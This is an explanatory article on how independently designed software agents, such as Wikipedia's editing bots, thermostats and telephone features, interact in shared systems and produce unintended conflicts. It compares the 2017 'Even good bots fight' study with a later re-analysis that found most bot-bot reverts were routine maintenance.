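# Unintended consequences of interacting autonomous programs in shared digital systems

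## What happens when simple programs share one system

Programs that act without a person approving each step now share web pages, price lists, computer networks and roads. Many are simple and follow a few fixed rules, which their designers wrote for one job and probably tested alone. When a second program acts on the same thing, the two may keep reversing each other's edits to a page, push a price up without limit or knock a service offline. People looking for the faulty program may not find one, because each program does exactly what its designer intended.

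Telephone engineers ran into this problem early. From the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges let them add features such as call forwarding to the basic phone call, and different developers wrote those features at different times. In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, written at AT&T, Zave (1999) blames the way features modify one another for runaway complexity, bugs and cost overruns in telephone software. A wider public heard of the problem much later, when Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) reported in *Even good bots fight* that programs meant to help Wikipedia often undid each other's edits.

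### Agents, bots and what they share

Tsvetkova and colleagues define a bot, or software agent, as a computer program that is persistent (its code runs continuously and can start itself), autonomous (it makes and carries out decisions without human intervention) and reactive (it registers the context it operates in and adapts to it). A program can meet this definition without being intelligent.

The definition comes partly from an older paper by Franklin and Graesser (1996). *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* defines an agent as a program that keeps sensing its environment and acting on it to further its own agenda, and whose actions change what it senses later. A payroll program does not meet this definition because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again, and its output does not normally change what it reads next time. A thermostat does meet it, which Franklin and Graesser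 accept as a risk of having a definition at all.

The condition about later sensing matters most when several agents share a system, because an action that changes what one agent will read next also changes what every other agent on that system will read next.

A bot in the narrower sense is an agent that works through an ordinary online account or service, as Wikipedia's editing bots do. The program that keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead is an agent but not a bot. A shared system is anything that several agents read and change, such as a page, a price list, a set of network records or a stretch of road. Tsvetkova and colleagues call it a "common field of interaction" and note that bots will interact there whether or not anyone designed them to. An unintended consequence is an outcome of the agents' combined actions that none of their designers aimed for.

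Bots come in many kinds, which Tsvetkova and colleagues sort by what the bots do and by whether their makers mean well:

| Activity | Benevolent | Malevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Web crawlers; researchers' bots | Spam bots that harvest e-mail addresses; Facebook bots that gather private information |
| Execute actions | Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots; moderating bots in chats and forums | Auction-site bots; high-frequency trading algorithms; gaming bots; bots that flood a site with traffic; viruses and worms; click-fraud bots |
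| Generate content | Wikipedia's editing bots; Twitter bots that post alerts or collect content | Advertising spam bots; bot farms that write favourable reviews |
| Emulate humans | Customer-service bots; poem-writing Twitter bots; IBM's Watson | Twitter bots that fake grassroots support; fake members of the dating site Ashley Madison |

High-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, are an odd entry in the malevolent column. The columns are, or should be, based on intended effect. Benevolent bots support people or cooperate with them, while malevolent ones exploit them. The trading algorithms are listed as malevolent because they exploit markets in ways that raise volatility and set off flash crashes (sudden, steep falls in price). But presumably no trading firm intends to cause a flash crash, so this entry is classified by outcome rather than intention.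 In any case, the maker's good intentions are a poor guide to how a bot will interact with other bots, since two well-meant programs can interact badly.

### A heater and a cooler

A heater and a cooler share a room, each with its own thermostat. The heater runs whenever the room is below 21 degrees, and the cooler runs whenever it is above 19. If the room starts at 15 degrees, only the heater runs at first. Once the temperature passes 19, the cooler starts while the heater is still running. The heater switches off only at 21 or above and the cooler only at 19 or below, so there is no temperature at which both are off.

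The room's temperature depends on which machine is stronger. If they are equally strong, it settles somewhere between 19 and 21 degrees and both machines keep running. If the heater is stronger, it warms the room to 21 and switches off, then starts again when the cooler brings the temperature back below 21. The room stays close to 21 and the cooler never stops. If the cooler is stronger, the room stays close to 19 and the heater never stops. A person in the room would hardly notice, because the temperature is a pleasant 20 degrees or so, but the wasted energy adds to the electricity bill.

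A heater set to run below 21 degrees and a cooler set to run above 19 will both run when the room is between 19 and 21. An engineer who tested either machine alone would have passed it, because the heater correctly brings a room up to 21 and the cooler correctly brings it down to 19. The fault is that the heater's threshold is higher than the cooler's, and the two thresholds are set in separate machines. Swapping the numbers, so that the heater runs below 19 and the cooler above 21, keeps both machines off from 19 to 21.

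Some building rules guard against this fault. In the US state of Washington, the Washington Administrative Code's *Thermostatic controls* section covers zones that have one thermostat for heating and another for cooling. A mechanical stop, a limit switch or software must keep the heating set point from exceeding the cooling set point. There must also be a gap of at least 5°F (2.8°C) in which both heating and cooling shut off or drop to a minimum, so the repaired room, with its gap of two degrees, would still break the rule. National Research Council Canada's *Sentence 5.2.11.1.(4)* records the intent of a similar Canadian energy rule, which is to keep a lowered heating thermostat from triggering the cooling, and a raised cooling thermostat from triggering the heating. Both rules constrain how the machines' settings relate rather than the machines themselves.

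### Three mechanisms

The heater and the cooler keep undoing each other's changes because no state of the shared system satisfies both of their rules. Zave gives a telephone version in which Alice's office number forwards her calls to a mobility service, which forwards them to wherever she is. When she is in her office, the service sends each call to the office number, which sends it back to the service.

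Two features can conflict without producing a visible loop. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) describes a subscriber who has both call waiting and forwarding-when-busy, and who is on the phone when another call comes in. The exchange can either forward the call, which defeats call waiting, or hold it, which defeats forwarding. One solution is to rank the features. Zave imagines an exchange that gives every treatment of a busy line a priority and applies only the highest one available, so that the others are overridden by design. She considers this a good interaction, and complains that most writers on the subject assume there are no good ones.

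In a feedback loop, an agent's action changes what other agents do, and their response changes its next action. The loop gain is the factor by which one pass around the loop multiplies a disturbance. The disturbance grows if the gain is above one and dies out if it is below one. For example, two loudspeakers in adjoining rooms might each have a program that turns it up when the other gets louder. Speaker A goes up by 1.5 units for every unit B goes up, and B goes up by 0.8 units for every unit A goes up. If someone turns B up by 10 units, A goes up by 15, and B responds by going up 12. The gain is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so after ten passes the original 10 units have become about 62. If A's factor were 1.1 instead, the gain would be 0.88, and fewer than 3 of the 10 units would be left after ten passes.

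The speakers' starting volumes satisfy both programs, whereas no state satisfies both the heater and the cooler. With a gain above one, however, the speakers do not return to those volumes after a disturbance. B's factor stayed at 0.8, but whether B takes part in a runaway depends on the other speaker's factor, which is set in someone else's program.

Besides gain, late information can keep a control loop from settling. In *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005) studied systems without central control, where agents make locally reasonable decisions based on out-of-date status reports and resource use swings back and forth. Suppose many programs always join the shorter of two queues, but receive the queue lengths a minute late. They keep joining the short queue after it has become the long one, then all switch at once. In *Self Managed Systems*, a report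 from HP's laboratories, Taylor and Tofts (2004) treat self-managing software as a control loop like any other. They want designers to rule out oscillation, chaotic behaviour and slow convergence before trusting it.

A race condition is a fault that appears only when independent processes act in a particular order or at particular times. There is a small worked example in MITRE's *CWE-362*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. An account holds 100, and two copies of a program handle transfers from it, one of 80 and one of 1:

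1. The first copy reads 100 and works out a new balance of 20, but a busy server delays the moment at which it saves that number.
2. The second copy reads the balance, which is still 100, and works out 99.
3. The first copy saves 20.
4. The second copy saves 99 over it.

Suppose two copies of a program transfer money from an account holding 100, one sending 80 and the other sending 1. If both read the balance before either updates it, and the second copy saves its result last, the account shows 99 instead of 19. MITRE presents this as something an attacker could arrange, but two honest transfers on a slow server could cause the same error. The usual fix is a lock, which makes the second copy wait to read the balance until the first has finished.

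Timing can also leave agents stuck without corrupting anything. In another of Zave's examples, Alice and Bob each switch on a feature that waits until both phones are free, rings its own subscriber and then rings the other person. When both phones become free, both features start at about the same time, and neither can reach both people. Each sets a short timer, and they try again at about the same time. This keeps happening, so the call never goes through, even though both phones are idle between attempts. The call would go through if one timer were somewhat longer than the other.

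These differences matter for testing. A heater and a cooler with opposed settings will fail as soon as they share a room, and will keep failing. A loop with a gain above one can appear to work normally until something disturbs it. Testing may not reveal a race at all. MITRE warns that tests which only observe a program from outside will miss races with very narrow timing windows.

### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable

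People often confuse three descriptions of a bad outcome. An outcome is unintended if nobody aimed at it, unforeseen if nobody expected it, and unforeseeable if nobody could have expected it with the knowledge of the time. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs more evidence. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend its side effects, but she knows about them and has weighed them against the benefit. Similarly, a company can start a program knowing that it will sometimes clash with others, because it has decided that the clashes cost less than preventing them would.

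In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton asked why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. *Robert Merton On The Importance Of Knowledge For Analyzing Social Actions* (Chopra) quotes his statement that the most obvious limit is "the existing state of knowledge". *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) also lists error and the "imperious immediacy of interests", which roughly means wanting a result too badly to consider its other consequences. People who make errors or don't consider the consequences could have done better, so only ignorance supports a claim that an outcome was unforeseeable, and that claim is weak if a close colleague knew.

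Writers on software often call such outcomes emergent. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul applies the word to behaviour that is not easily predictable from the behaviour of the components, which leaves open that it could be predicted with effort. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of SRI slides, Rushby asks whether these failures are emergent or just unexpected and answers "probably the latter". He attributes them all to some kind of ignorance. For instance, engineers may verify that components A and B together deliver one property and that A and C together deliver another. The system can still fail if C behaves in a way nobody considered and disturbs the interaction between A and B, even though every component meets its own specification.

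Rushby does allow for a harder case, in which no accurate description of a system is simpler than the system itself and the only way to learn what it will do is to simulate it. Even then, someone who has the rules of all the parts and thinks to run them together can foresee what the system will do.

These clashes can still be hard to predict, mostly because features can combine in so many ways. Calder and colleagues point out that each new feature multiplies the scenarios in which something could go wrong, until there are too many to check by hand or with simple tests. Twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, even before counting the different orders in which they can act. An engineer may be quite sure that some pair will clash but have no practical way to find out which. It seems fair to say that the engineer foresaw the kind of clash but not the specific one. The people who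 write two agents may also never have heard of each other, in which case neither has both sets of rules to examine.

By this standard, the heater and the cooler produce an unintended outcome, and the people who bought them may well not have foreseen it. It was foreseeable, though, because two numbers are enough to work it out, and building regulators in Washington State have forbidden it.

The same distinction applies to the cases that follow, starting with Wikipedia. Tsvetkova and colleagues write of "unintended consequences" there, and also of bots that interact "as unpredictably" as humans do. The consequences were unintended if no bot's owner wanted a conflict, but calling the interactions unpredictable requires separate evidence that nobody could have worked them out beforehand.

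## Wikipedia's editing bots: the 2017 study that found them fighting

Volunteers write Wikipedia, but bots do much of the routine upkeep. They remove vandalism, check spelling, greet newcomers, look for copyright violations and link each article to its counterparts in other languages. In 2014 they made about 15% of all edits across the language editions, though bots are usually fewer than one in a thousand editors. In small and endangered languages, they make more than half of the edits and sometimes all of them, mainly by adding links. Every bot needs official approval, runs from its own account and is meant to improve the encyclopedia.

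Tsvetkova and colleagues found that some pairs of Wikipedia bots kept undoing each other's edits for years, although the researchers consider it natural to expect bots to interact predictably and uneventfully. Yasseri (2017) writes in *Even good bots fight and a typology of Internet bots* that nobody had used hard data to study an ecosystem of internet bots at this scale before. Yasseri, a physicist by training, wrote the study with a sociologist, a computer engineer and a philosopher.

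### Finding the bots and the reverts

A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page, undoing any later changes. The study is mostly about bot-bot reverts, in which one bot undoes another bot's edit. Wikipedia publishes the edit history of its pages for download, so the researchers could search whole editions at once. They used the English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French, Portuguese, Chinese, Hebrew, Arabic, Hungarian, Persian, Czech and Romanian editions. *Dynamics of Disagreement* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and Yasseri, 2016) had studied reverts between people in the same 13 editions. The records begin on 15 January 2001 and end between February 2010 and October 2011, depending on when the team collected each edition's data.

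Wikipedia asks owners to identify bots in their account names, so the researchers collected every name containing some spelling of "bot" and added the accounts that held official bot status in August 2015. This gave them 6,627 possible bots. If an account's user page linked to exactly one other account, they accepted the first as a bot and the second as its owner. They checked the rest by hand, and most of those turned out to be people or vandals. They ended up with 1,549 bots, each with a known owner. They counted several bots with the same owner as one, since these were usually successive generations of the same program, so the study's "per bot" figures are strictly per owner.

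To find reverts, the researchers computed a hash of the article's full text after every edit. A hash is a short string calculated from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash and different texts almost never do, so a repeated hash means that the page has returned to an earlier wording. Suppose editor A saves a page, B changes a date, C adds a sentence, and D then restores A's version exactly. D's version has the same hash as A's. The study counts this as D reverting B, who made the first edit after A's version, but not C, even though D also removed C's sentence. *Dynamics of Disagreement* follows the same rule, because linking D to everyone in between would have made the networks considerably denser.

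This method works in any language and on any subject, which made it feasible to study 13 editions. But it misses partial reversals and doesn't show why the edits it finds were reverted. Tsvetkova and colleagues treat systematic reverts as a sign of controversy and conflict. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disputed this assumption later the same year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, arguing that most of these bot-bot reverts were not conflict.

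### Drawing an exchange as a curve

A count of reverts doesn't show whether two bots take turns or one simply keeps correcting the other. To separate these cases, the authors drew a curve for each pair of editors, *i* and *j*. The curve starts at zero, goes up by one whenever *i* reverts *j*, and goes down by one whenever *j* reverts *i*:

y₀ = 0

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + 1 if *i* reverts *j* at time *t*

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − 1 if *j* reverts *i* at time *t*

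They assign the labels *i* and *j* so that the curve is at or above zero for most of its length. If rᵢ is the number of times *i* reverted *j*, and rⱼ the number of times *j* reverted *i*, then three numbers describe the curve:

- Latency is the mean of log₁₀ Δt, where Δt is the time in seconds between one revert and the next.
- Imbalance is |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (rᵢ + rⱼ), the share of reverts left over after each side's reverts cancel the other's.
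- Reciprocity is the number of turning points divided by (rᵢ + rⱼ − 1). A turning point occurs when the next revert comes from the other editor.

Suppose the reverts come in the order *i, j, i, j, i, i*. The curve runs 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. Editor *i* has made four reverts and *j* two, so the imbalance is 2/6, or about 0.33. There are five steps from one revert to the next, and the reverting side changes at the first four of them, so the reciprocity is 4/5. Two other orders of six reverts give quite different values:

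| Order of reverts | Curve | Imbalance | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| i, j, i, j, i, i | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 2/6 | 4/5 |
| i, i, i, j, j, j | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/5 |
| i, i, i, i, i, i | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the two editors revert each other equally often, but the reverting switches from one editor to the other only once. Imbalance alone would therefore be a poor measure of back-and-forth.

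Using a logarithm in the latency limits the effect of a few very long gaps, but it also gives short gaps a lot of weight. If four of the five gaps in the example last 30 days and the fifth lasts a minute, the ordinary mean is 24 days, while the latency corresponds to about three and a half days.

None of the three formulas accounts for which page a revert happened on. If *i* reverts *j* on one article and *j* reverts *i* on another a month later, the curve rises and falls just as it would if they were fighting over one sentence. This matters for Xqbot and Darknessbot, one of the study's best-known pairs. According to a news item from Columbia Engineering, Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of Darknessbot's edits between 2009 and 2010, and Darknessbot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's. The imbalance is about 0.08, which is very even. But the two bots met on 3,629 different articles, which averages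 barely more than one revert per article, so on most of those pages there was probably no reply.

### How often, and compared with whom

Over the ten years, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, or less than once a month, while a person reverted other people 3 times. Bots also edit far more than people do, and Tsvetkova and colleagues state that the higher number does not mean bots fight more. Reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and other editors undo a smaller share of bots' edits.

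The average bot reverted other bots 35 times as often as the average person reverted other people, but the comparison reverses when reverts are divided by the number of edits. The study's supporting table lists 0.002 bot-bot reverts per edit on English Wikipedia, against 0.079 reverts per edit between people, so people reverted each other roughly forty times as often per edit.

The Oxford Internet Institute misreported the study's figure of 105 reverts as "three times the rate of human reverts" in its press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017). The 3 in the paper is the average number of reverts per person, not a ratio.

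Bots on German Wikipedia reverted each other 24 times on average, compared with 185 times on Portuguese Wikipedia. The press release presents the German figure as a sign of relative efficiency. In a post on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Milena Tsvetkova* page, the lead author writes that the same bots operate in both editions and fight less in German because the environment is different. But the paper reports that the difference disappears after allowing for how much more the Portuguese bots edit. The supporting table lists 0.004 bot-bot reverts per edit in German, 0.006 in Portuguese, and a lower figure than either in English. The two averages are therefore weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that bots may behave differently in different cultures.

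### Slower exchanges, with more replies

In the study, bots and people differed more clearly in timing. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, while the typical gaps between people's reverts were 2 minutes, 24 hours and a year. In the interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), Yasseri says he considers this the most striking contrast in the study. He describes human conflicts as heating up quickly and then disappearing, while bots undo each other steadily in conflicts that can last for years.

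Bots are probably slower to respond than people because they work their way through the encyclopedia and find another bot's edit only when they reach it. A person can follow live changes to a short list of articles and respond at once. Wikipedia's bot policy also usually requires a pause of 10 seconds between edits, or 5 for anti-vandalism work. At one edit every 10 seconds, a bot makes 8,640 edits a day, so a bot with about 259,000 pages to change would take about a month to return to the same page.

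Bots were also more likely than people to revert each other in both directions. In the English edition, 46% of bot pairs had at least one reciprocated revert, meaning one that the undone editor answered with another revert, compared with 9% of human pairs. Across the 13 editions, the share ranged from 43% to 60% for bots and from 8% to 18% for people. Volume alone may explain some of this gap, since two bots that cross paths hundreds of times have many more chances to revert in both directions than two people who meet once. The study's main comparison is more convincing because it includes only pairs with more than five reverts between them.

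To compare pairs of bots with pairs of people, the researchers used k-means clustering, which sorts cases into a chosen number of groups, *k*, so that each case lies close to the average of its group. They sorted the pairs into four groups by latency, imbalance and reciprocity. Two of these contain lopsided exchanges, one fast and one slow. The third contains somewhat balanced exchanges, and the fourth contains well balanced ones, whose curves zigzag around zero. Pairs of bots were more often slow and more often balanced than pairs of people.

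The choice of four groups is weakly supported, as Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge. They ran two tests to choose *k*, the number of groups. The elbow method looks for the point after which extra groups hardly reduce the error, and it favoured four. The silhouette method, which checks how well separated the groups are, indicated that the data do not cluster well at all. They kept four groups because these made intuitive sense, and they do not claim that the groups are natural to the data. The groups seem fine as bins for comparing bots with people, but the study did not discover four kinds of bot conflict.

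Exchanges between bots were also more balanced in the smaller editions. "Even Good Bots Fight" suggests that bots are more active there and so encounter each other more often, but it finds it odd that conflict is more likely where there are fewer bots and coordination should be easier.

"Even Good Bots Fight" also expresses concern about the trend over time. The number of bot-bot reverts kept rising through the decade even as the growth in bots and their activity slowed. The share of pairs with a reciprocated revert stayed roughly level, and the paper concludes from this that owners had not learned to identify bot conflicts faster. That may be true, but the data cover only who reverted whom, when and in which article, not what owners noticed or did.

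### The authors' explanation

Most of the disagreement came from bots that create and change links between language editions. Xqbot, EmausBot, SieBot and VolkovBot, which specialise in these links, were among those that reverted the most other bots. A few bots accounted for most reverts in every edition studied. The articles with the most bot-bot reverts also tended to be the same across languages, including those on Uzbekistan, Estonia, Niels Bohr, Arnold Schwarzenegger and Pervez Musharraf. People fought mostly over local figures and subjects, which differed between languages. The researchers infer that much of the trouble between bots arose across editions rather than within them.

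The study suggests that the bots fought because of a lack of coordination. Individual editors create and run the bots and, according to the study, have no formal way to coordinate with other owners. Editions also have slightly different naming rules. Geiger and Halfaker explain that the links were stored in the text of each article, so every edition had its own copy of the list. If two bots followed different editions' conventions, each might treat the other's link as an error and change it back. Their rules would be opposed, like those of the heater and the cooler, because no version of the list would fit both.

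"Even Good Bots Fight" suggests that the bots' lack of coordination "may be due" to the naming rules, which is a reasonable guess. The paper bases this on patterns in the reverts and does not set out the rules of any two bots to show where they clash. It also describes Wikipedia as "gated and monitored", which fits a little awkwardly with a lack of coordination. Both can be true, since a reviewer may approve each bot on its own merits and still miss that two of them clash.

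The antagonism surprised Yasseri because the bots were not competitors. In an interview with him and his colleagues, he points out that the bots all follow the same rules and work towards the same goal. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher and co-author of the study, concludes that good mechanisms do not ensure a good outcome without a framework of rules that promotes collaboration. In the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, he calls this framework "infra-ethics" and wants people to design it as carefully as the agents themselves.

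The study gives less support to the claim that bots interact as unpredictably as people do. It measured latency, imbalance and reciprocity, which describe an exchange after it has happened, and did not test whether anyone could predict what two bots would do from their rules. An owner who could read both programs might have worked out the result.

### After 2013

In their 2017 paper, Tsvetkova and colleagues write that they believe the conflict they observed "no longer occurs today". Link bots had produced most of the reverts in the study. At the beginning of 2013, many language editions started to take their inter-language links from Wikidata, a shared database that volunteers edit and that supports all of Wikipedia, and bot activity on Wikipedia then fell sharply. The researchers inferred from this change that the conflict had ended, since their own data end in 2011. They leave open whether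 the same bots continued the conflict inside Wikidata.

If they are right, nobody had to make the individual bots smarter. Editors moved the links from the separate articles into one place, which removed most of the copies that the bots had been correcting.

"Even Good Bots Fight" also notes that the disagreements made up a small proportion of the bots' editing, and that Wikipedia is unusual in approving and labeling its bots. Many malevolent bots, such as those that spread political propaganda, coordinate in networks under common control, and researchers must learn to identify them before they can study how they interact.

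"Even Good Bots Fight" applies its findings well beyond Wikipedia. It says that understanding what affects interactions between bots is crucial for managing social media, providing adequate cybersecurity and designing autonomous vehicles that function well. The paper offers no data on any of these fields, and it describes its own subject as "a very small region of the botosphere".

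## Wikipedia's editing bots: the re-analysis that found mostly maintenance

The 2017 study treated a revert between two bots as a sign of conflict. That June, Aaron Halfaker, a research scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, objected that the researchers had never checked whether this was true of bots. His review is part of *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), a research roundup in a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. Halfaker noticed in the study's data that many reverts came years after the edit they undid and followed a person's action. In one example, somebody renamed the article on Mohammad Beheshti, and RussBot corrected a page that redirected readers to it. Two years later somebody else restored the old name, and Addbot changed the redirect back. Under the study's method, this counted as Addbot reverting RussBot.

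By November, Geiger and Halfaker had repeated the count of bot-bot reverts on more data and examined what the bots were doing. They concluded that at most 4% of the reverts in articles were conflicts, and probably about 0.5%.

### Counting again

The first study's published data stopped in 2010 and left out much of the detail about each edit. Geiger and Halfaker therefore analyzed the edit histories of seven editions (English, German, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and French) from January 2001 to December 2016. They found reverts by hashing, as the first study had, but identified bots differently. Because searching for names that contain "bot" misses accounts such as ArticleGrinder, they used Wikipedia's records of which accounts hold or once held bot status, and lists that editors keep, identifying 6,522 accounts across all languages.

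The re-analysis found 924,945 bot-bot reverts, of which 561,936 were in articles. Many of the rest were on pages that work as queues. On one English Wikipedia page, bots such as ClueBot NG report suspected vandals to administrators, and other bots delete each report after an administrator has dealt with it. Deleting a report can return the page to an earlier wording, which the hash method counts as a revert. That page accounts for 54,946 of the bot-bot reverts.

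In articles, the median time between a bot's edit and the revert that undid it was 62 days. It was 138 days on the English Wikipedia and 13 on the Japanese. A revert after five minutes is much more likely to be a conflict between bots than one after five years, because Wikipedia's rules and article titles change over the years. A long delay doesn't prove that the bots weren't in conflict, though, and Geiger and Halfaker don't claim it does.

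The re-analysis also counted how often two bots reverted each other on the same article. For 93.9% of the reverts, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that article. Another 4.5% belonged to exchanges with a single reply, and about 1.5% to longer ones. The 2017 study's figure of 46% for English bot pairs with a reciprocated revert is compatible with this because that study counted a reply on any article.

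The new count could miss some disputes too. Suppose bots A and C follow one naming rule and bots B and D follow another. A adds a link, B removes it, C puts it back and D removes it again. This dispute has three reverts, but no two bots have reverted each other, so all three count as unanswered. Dozens of bots maintained the same links, so this could have happened, and a count by pairs can't rule it out.

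The counts are also evidence about why bots undo each other so slowly. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024) attributes this to how rarely two bots with conflicting instructions meet. Geiger and Halfaker's cases suggest another reason, that a bot often has nothing to correct until a person renames something. If Yasseri's account covered most of the reverts, the same pairs of bots should have kept returning to the same articles, but they mostly didn't.

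### Two bots tidying up after three people

The press had described Xqbot and Darknessbot as one of the pairs of bots in fiercest conflict. Geiger and Halfaker traced one of their interactions, on a page about relations between Japan and the United States.

When an editor renames a Wikipedia article, its old title becomes a redirect, a page with no text of its own that forwards readers to the new title. If somebody renames the article again, the first redirect still points to the second title, which now only forwards readers to the third. This is a double redirect. Bots fix it by pointing the oldest title straight at the newest. In this case the editors were changing the punctuation between "Japan" and "United States":

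| Date | What happened | Where the original title then pointed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | An editor replaced the hyphen in the article's title with a dash | The title with a plain dash |
| 15 February 2009 | A second editor put spaces around the dash | Still the plain dash, now a double redirect |
| Under five hours later | Xqbot fixed the double redirect | The title with a spaced dash |
| 15 September 2009 | A third editor removed the spaces | Still the spaced dash, again a double redirect |
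| The same day | Darknessbot fixed the double redirect | The title with a plain dash |

Darknessbot's edit left the redirect exactly as it had been in July 2008, so the hash method counts the edit as a revert of Xqbot. The article had other redirects, and fixing those produced 24 more reverts within a few minutes.

Both bots were running the same code, from a shared library called pywikibot. If Darknessbot had run in February and Xqbot in September, each would have made the other's edits. Unlike the heater and the cooler, they followed the same rule, which gave one correct target at any given moment. The editors may not have disagreed either, since the second and third both cited Wikipedia's style manual, which had apparently changed between February and September.

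One redirect doesn't show what the two bots did on all the other pages where they interacted, but barely one revert per page looks much more like routine maintenance than a sustained conflict.

Some other pairs of bots undo each other's edits because each does half of one job. When an administrator locks an article against editing, one bot adds a notice, and another removes it when the lock expires. The first bot acts only while the lock is on and the second only when it is off, so their rules don't overlap, even though their edits can look like a long conflict on an article that administrators lock often.

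### Addbot and the move to Wikidata

In March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia over 20 days. Geiger and Halfaker open their paper with a parody that describes this as a "rampage", as someone might conclude from the reverts alone.

Once Wikidata held the links between language editions, the copies in each article's text were redundant. On 14 February 2013, Adam Shoreland proposed that his bot, Addbot, remove them. Addbot would check whether Wikidata listed an article, fetch the links stored there and delete only those from the article's text. English Wikipedia's reviewers discussed the plan and approved it within two days. Shoreland also sought approval from other editions and kept a public page showing where the bot had permission to run.

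The figure of 146,614 seems inconsistent with another in the same paper, which gives 99,694 bot-bot reverts in English articles for all of 2013. The two must count different things. Perhaps the larger one includes pages other than articles, or every edit that Addbot undid rather than one per revert. Either way, the yearly counts peaked in 2013. Tsvetkova and colleagues had credited Wikidata with ending the conflict between link bots, but by their own measure the move to Wikidata would have been the worst period of bot conflict on record.

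### Sorting the reverts by their edit summaries

Geiger and Halfaker had half a million reverts, too many to read one by one, so they sorted them by their edit summaries, the short notes that editors attach to their changes. English Wikipedia requires bots to leave informative summaries. The researchers read examples, identified the kind of job each belonged to and wrote a text pattern to find similar summaries. They then checked a random sample of the matches, corrected the pattern if necessary and repeated the process on the reverts that remained unsorted. They ended up with more than 60 patterns.

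To check the result, the researchers compared the text before and after the edit for 1% of the reverts in each large category and 100 in each small one, separately for each language. One of the mistakes they found was treating any link with a language code as a sign of work on links between editions, when some bots used such links to refer to their own edition. They rewrote the pattern to exclude those links.

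Fixing double redirects and maintaining links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of the bot-bot reverts in articles. In the English edition, the two were about equally common, at 45% and 49%. In the German edition, link maintenance alone made up more than 95%.

The 4% ceiling comes from adding up everything that might be conflict: the identified fights, the reverts whose summary contained the word "revert", and the reverts that could not be classified. Together these came to 3.5% of the total.

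For the lower estimate, they kept only reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same article. In this smaller set, they counted 1,732 reverts from known fights, 313 with "revert" in the summary and 962 unclassified, for a total of 3,007, or about 0.5% of all bot-bot reverts in articles.

That estimate looks slightly too low. Known fights make up 1.39% of the 244,793 bot-bot reverts in English articles. That is about 3,400 reverts in one language, already more than 3,007, so the filter must have removed some reverts that the researchers had labelled as fights. A figure between 0.6% and 4% fits their numbers better.

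The sorting also depends on a judgement about links between editions. About 30,600 reverts were both quick and repeated, the two signs of conflict that Geiger and Halfaker looked for. They set most of these aside because the summaries showed routine jobs, including about 16,500 for links between editions and 10,400 for double redirects. This is reasonable for double redirects, which have a single right answer, but less secure for links, because two bots can both report that they are updating links and still disagree about which foreign article is the right counterpart. Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected roughly this. Geiger and Halfaker attribute the link reverts to people renaming articles, but they don't trace an exchange between two link bots as they did for Xqbot and Darknessbot. Even if all 30,600 reverts were real disputes, they would be only about 5.5% of the total.

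Geiger and Halfaker's percentages also pool 16 years of data. Bots reverted each other 13,512 times in English articles in 2010 and more than seven times as often in 2013, when they were clearing out the old links. Much of the maintenance in the pooled data therefore took place after the first study's data ended. The median time between an English edit and its revert rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that part of this increase may reflect a real decline in conflict. If so, conflict would have made up a larger share of reverts in the decade that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied than in the pooled data.

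A more basic weakness of edit summaries is that a bot's developer writes them in advance, so they describe what the bot is supposed to do even when it is broken. The timing of reverts provides some independent evidence that the labels correspond to different kinds of activity. Reverts labelled as the removal of lock notices cluster at 7 and 30 days, the two most common lock lengths, while the gaps in known fights are mostly between a minute and a day.

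### The fights that were real

Mathbot and FrescoBot followed conflicting rules. A link on Wikipedia can specify both the article it leads to and the words that readers see. If the two are the same, writing both is redundant, so FrescoBot shortened such links. Mathbot, which maintained alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, always wrote the long form. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened the links in these lists, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update.

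This continued from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 reverts. Readers would have seen no difference, which may be why nobody noticed sooner. The developer fixed it after somebody raised it on a discussion page.

Mathbot was also the subject of a dispute between bot developers. Its lists linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list several articles with similar names. English Wikipedia discourages both kinds of link, so other bots kept changing them and Mathbot kept restoring them. Mathbot's developer thought the links were useful to the mathematics editors and asked the other developers to make an exception, but they refused. After two months and 17,500 words of argument, the editors agreed that Mathbot would follow the guideline in the public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematics editors. Here the developers themselves disagreed, so changing either program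 without discussion would have meant overruling someone.

RussBot and Cydebot undid each other's edits because only Cydebot received the instruction to use a new category name. Articles about games for a Nintendo console belonged in a category called "Super NES games", and the category with the console's full name redirected there. RussBot moved articles filed under a redirected category to the right one. In August 2009 editors decided to use the full name instead. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to remove the old redirect. After Cydebot moved them, RussBot followed the redirect and moved them back, and Cydebot then moved them again.

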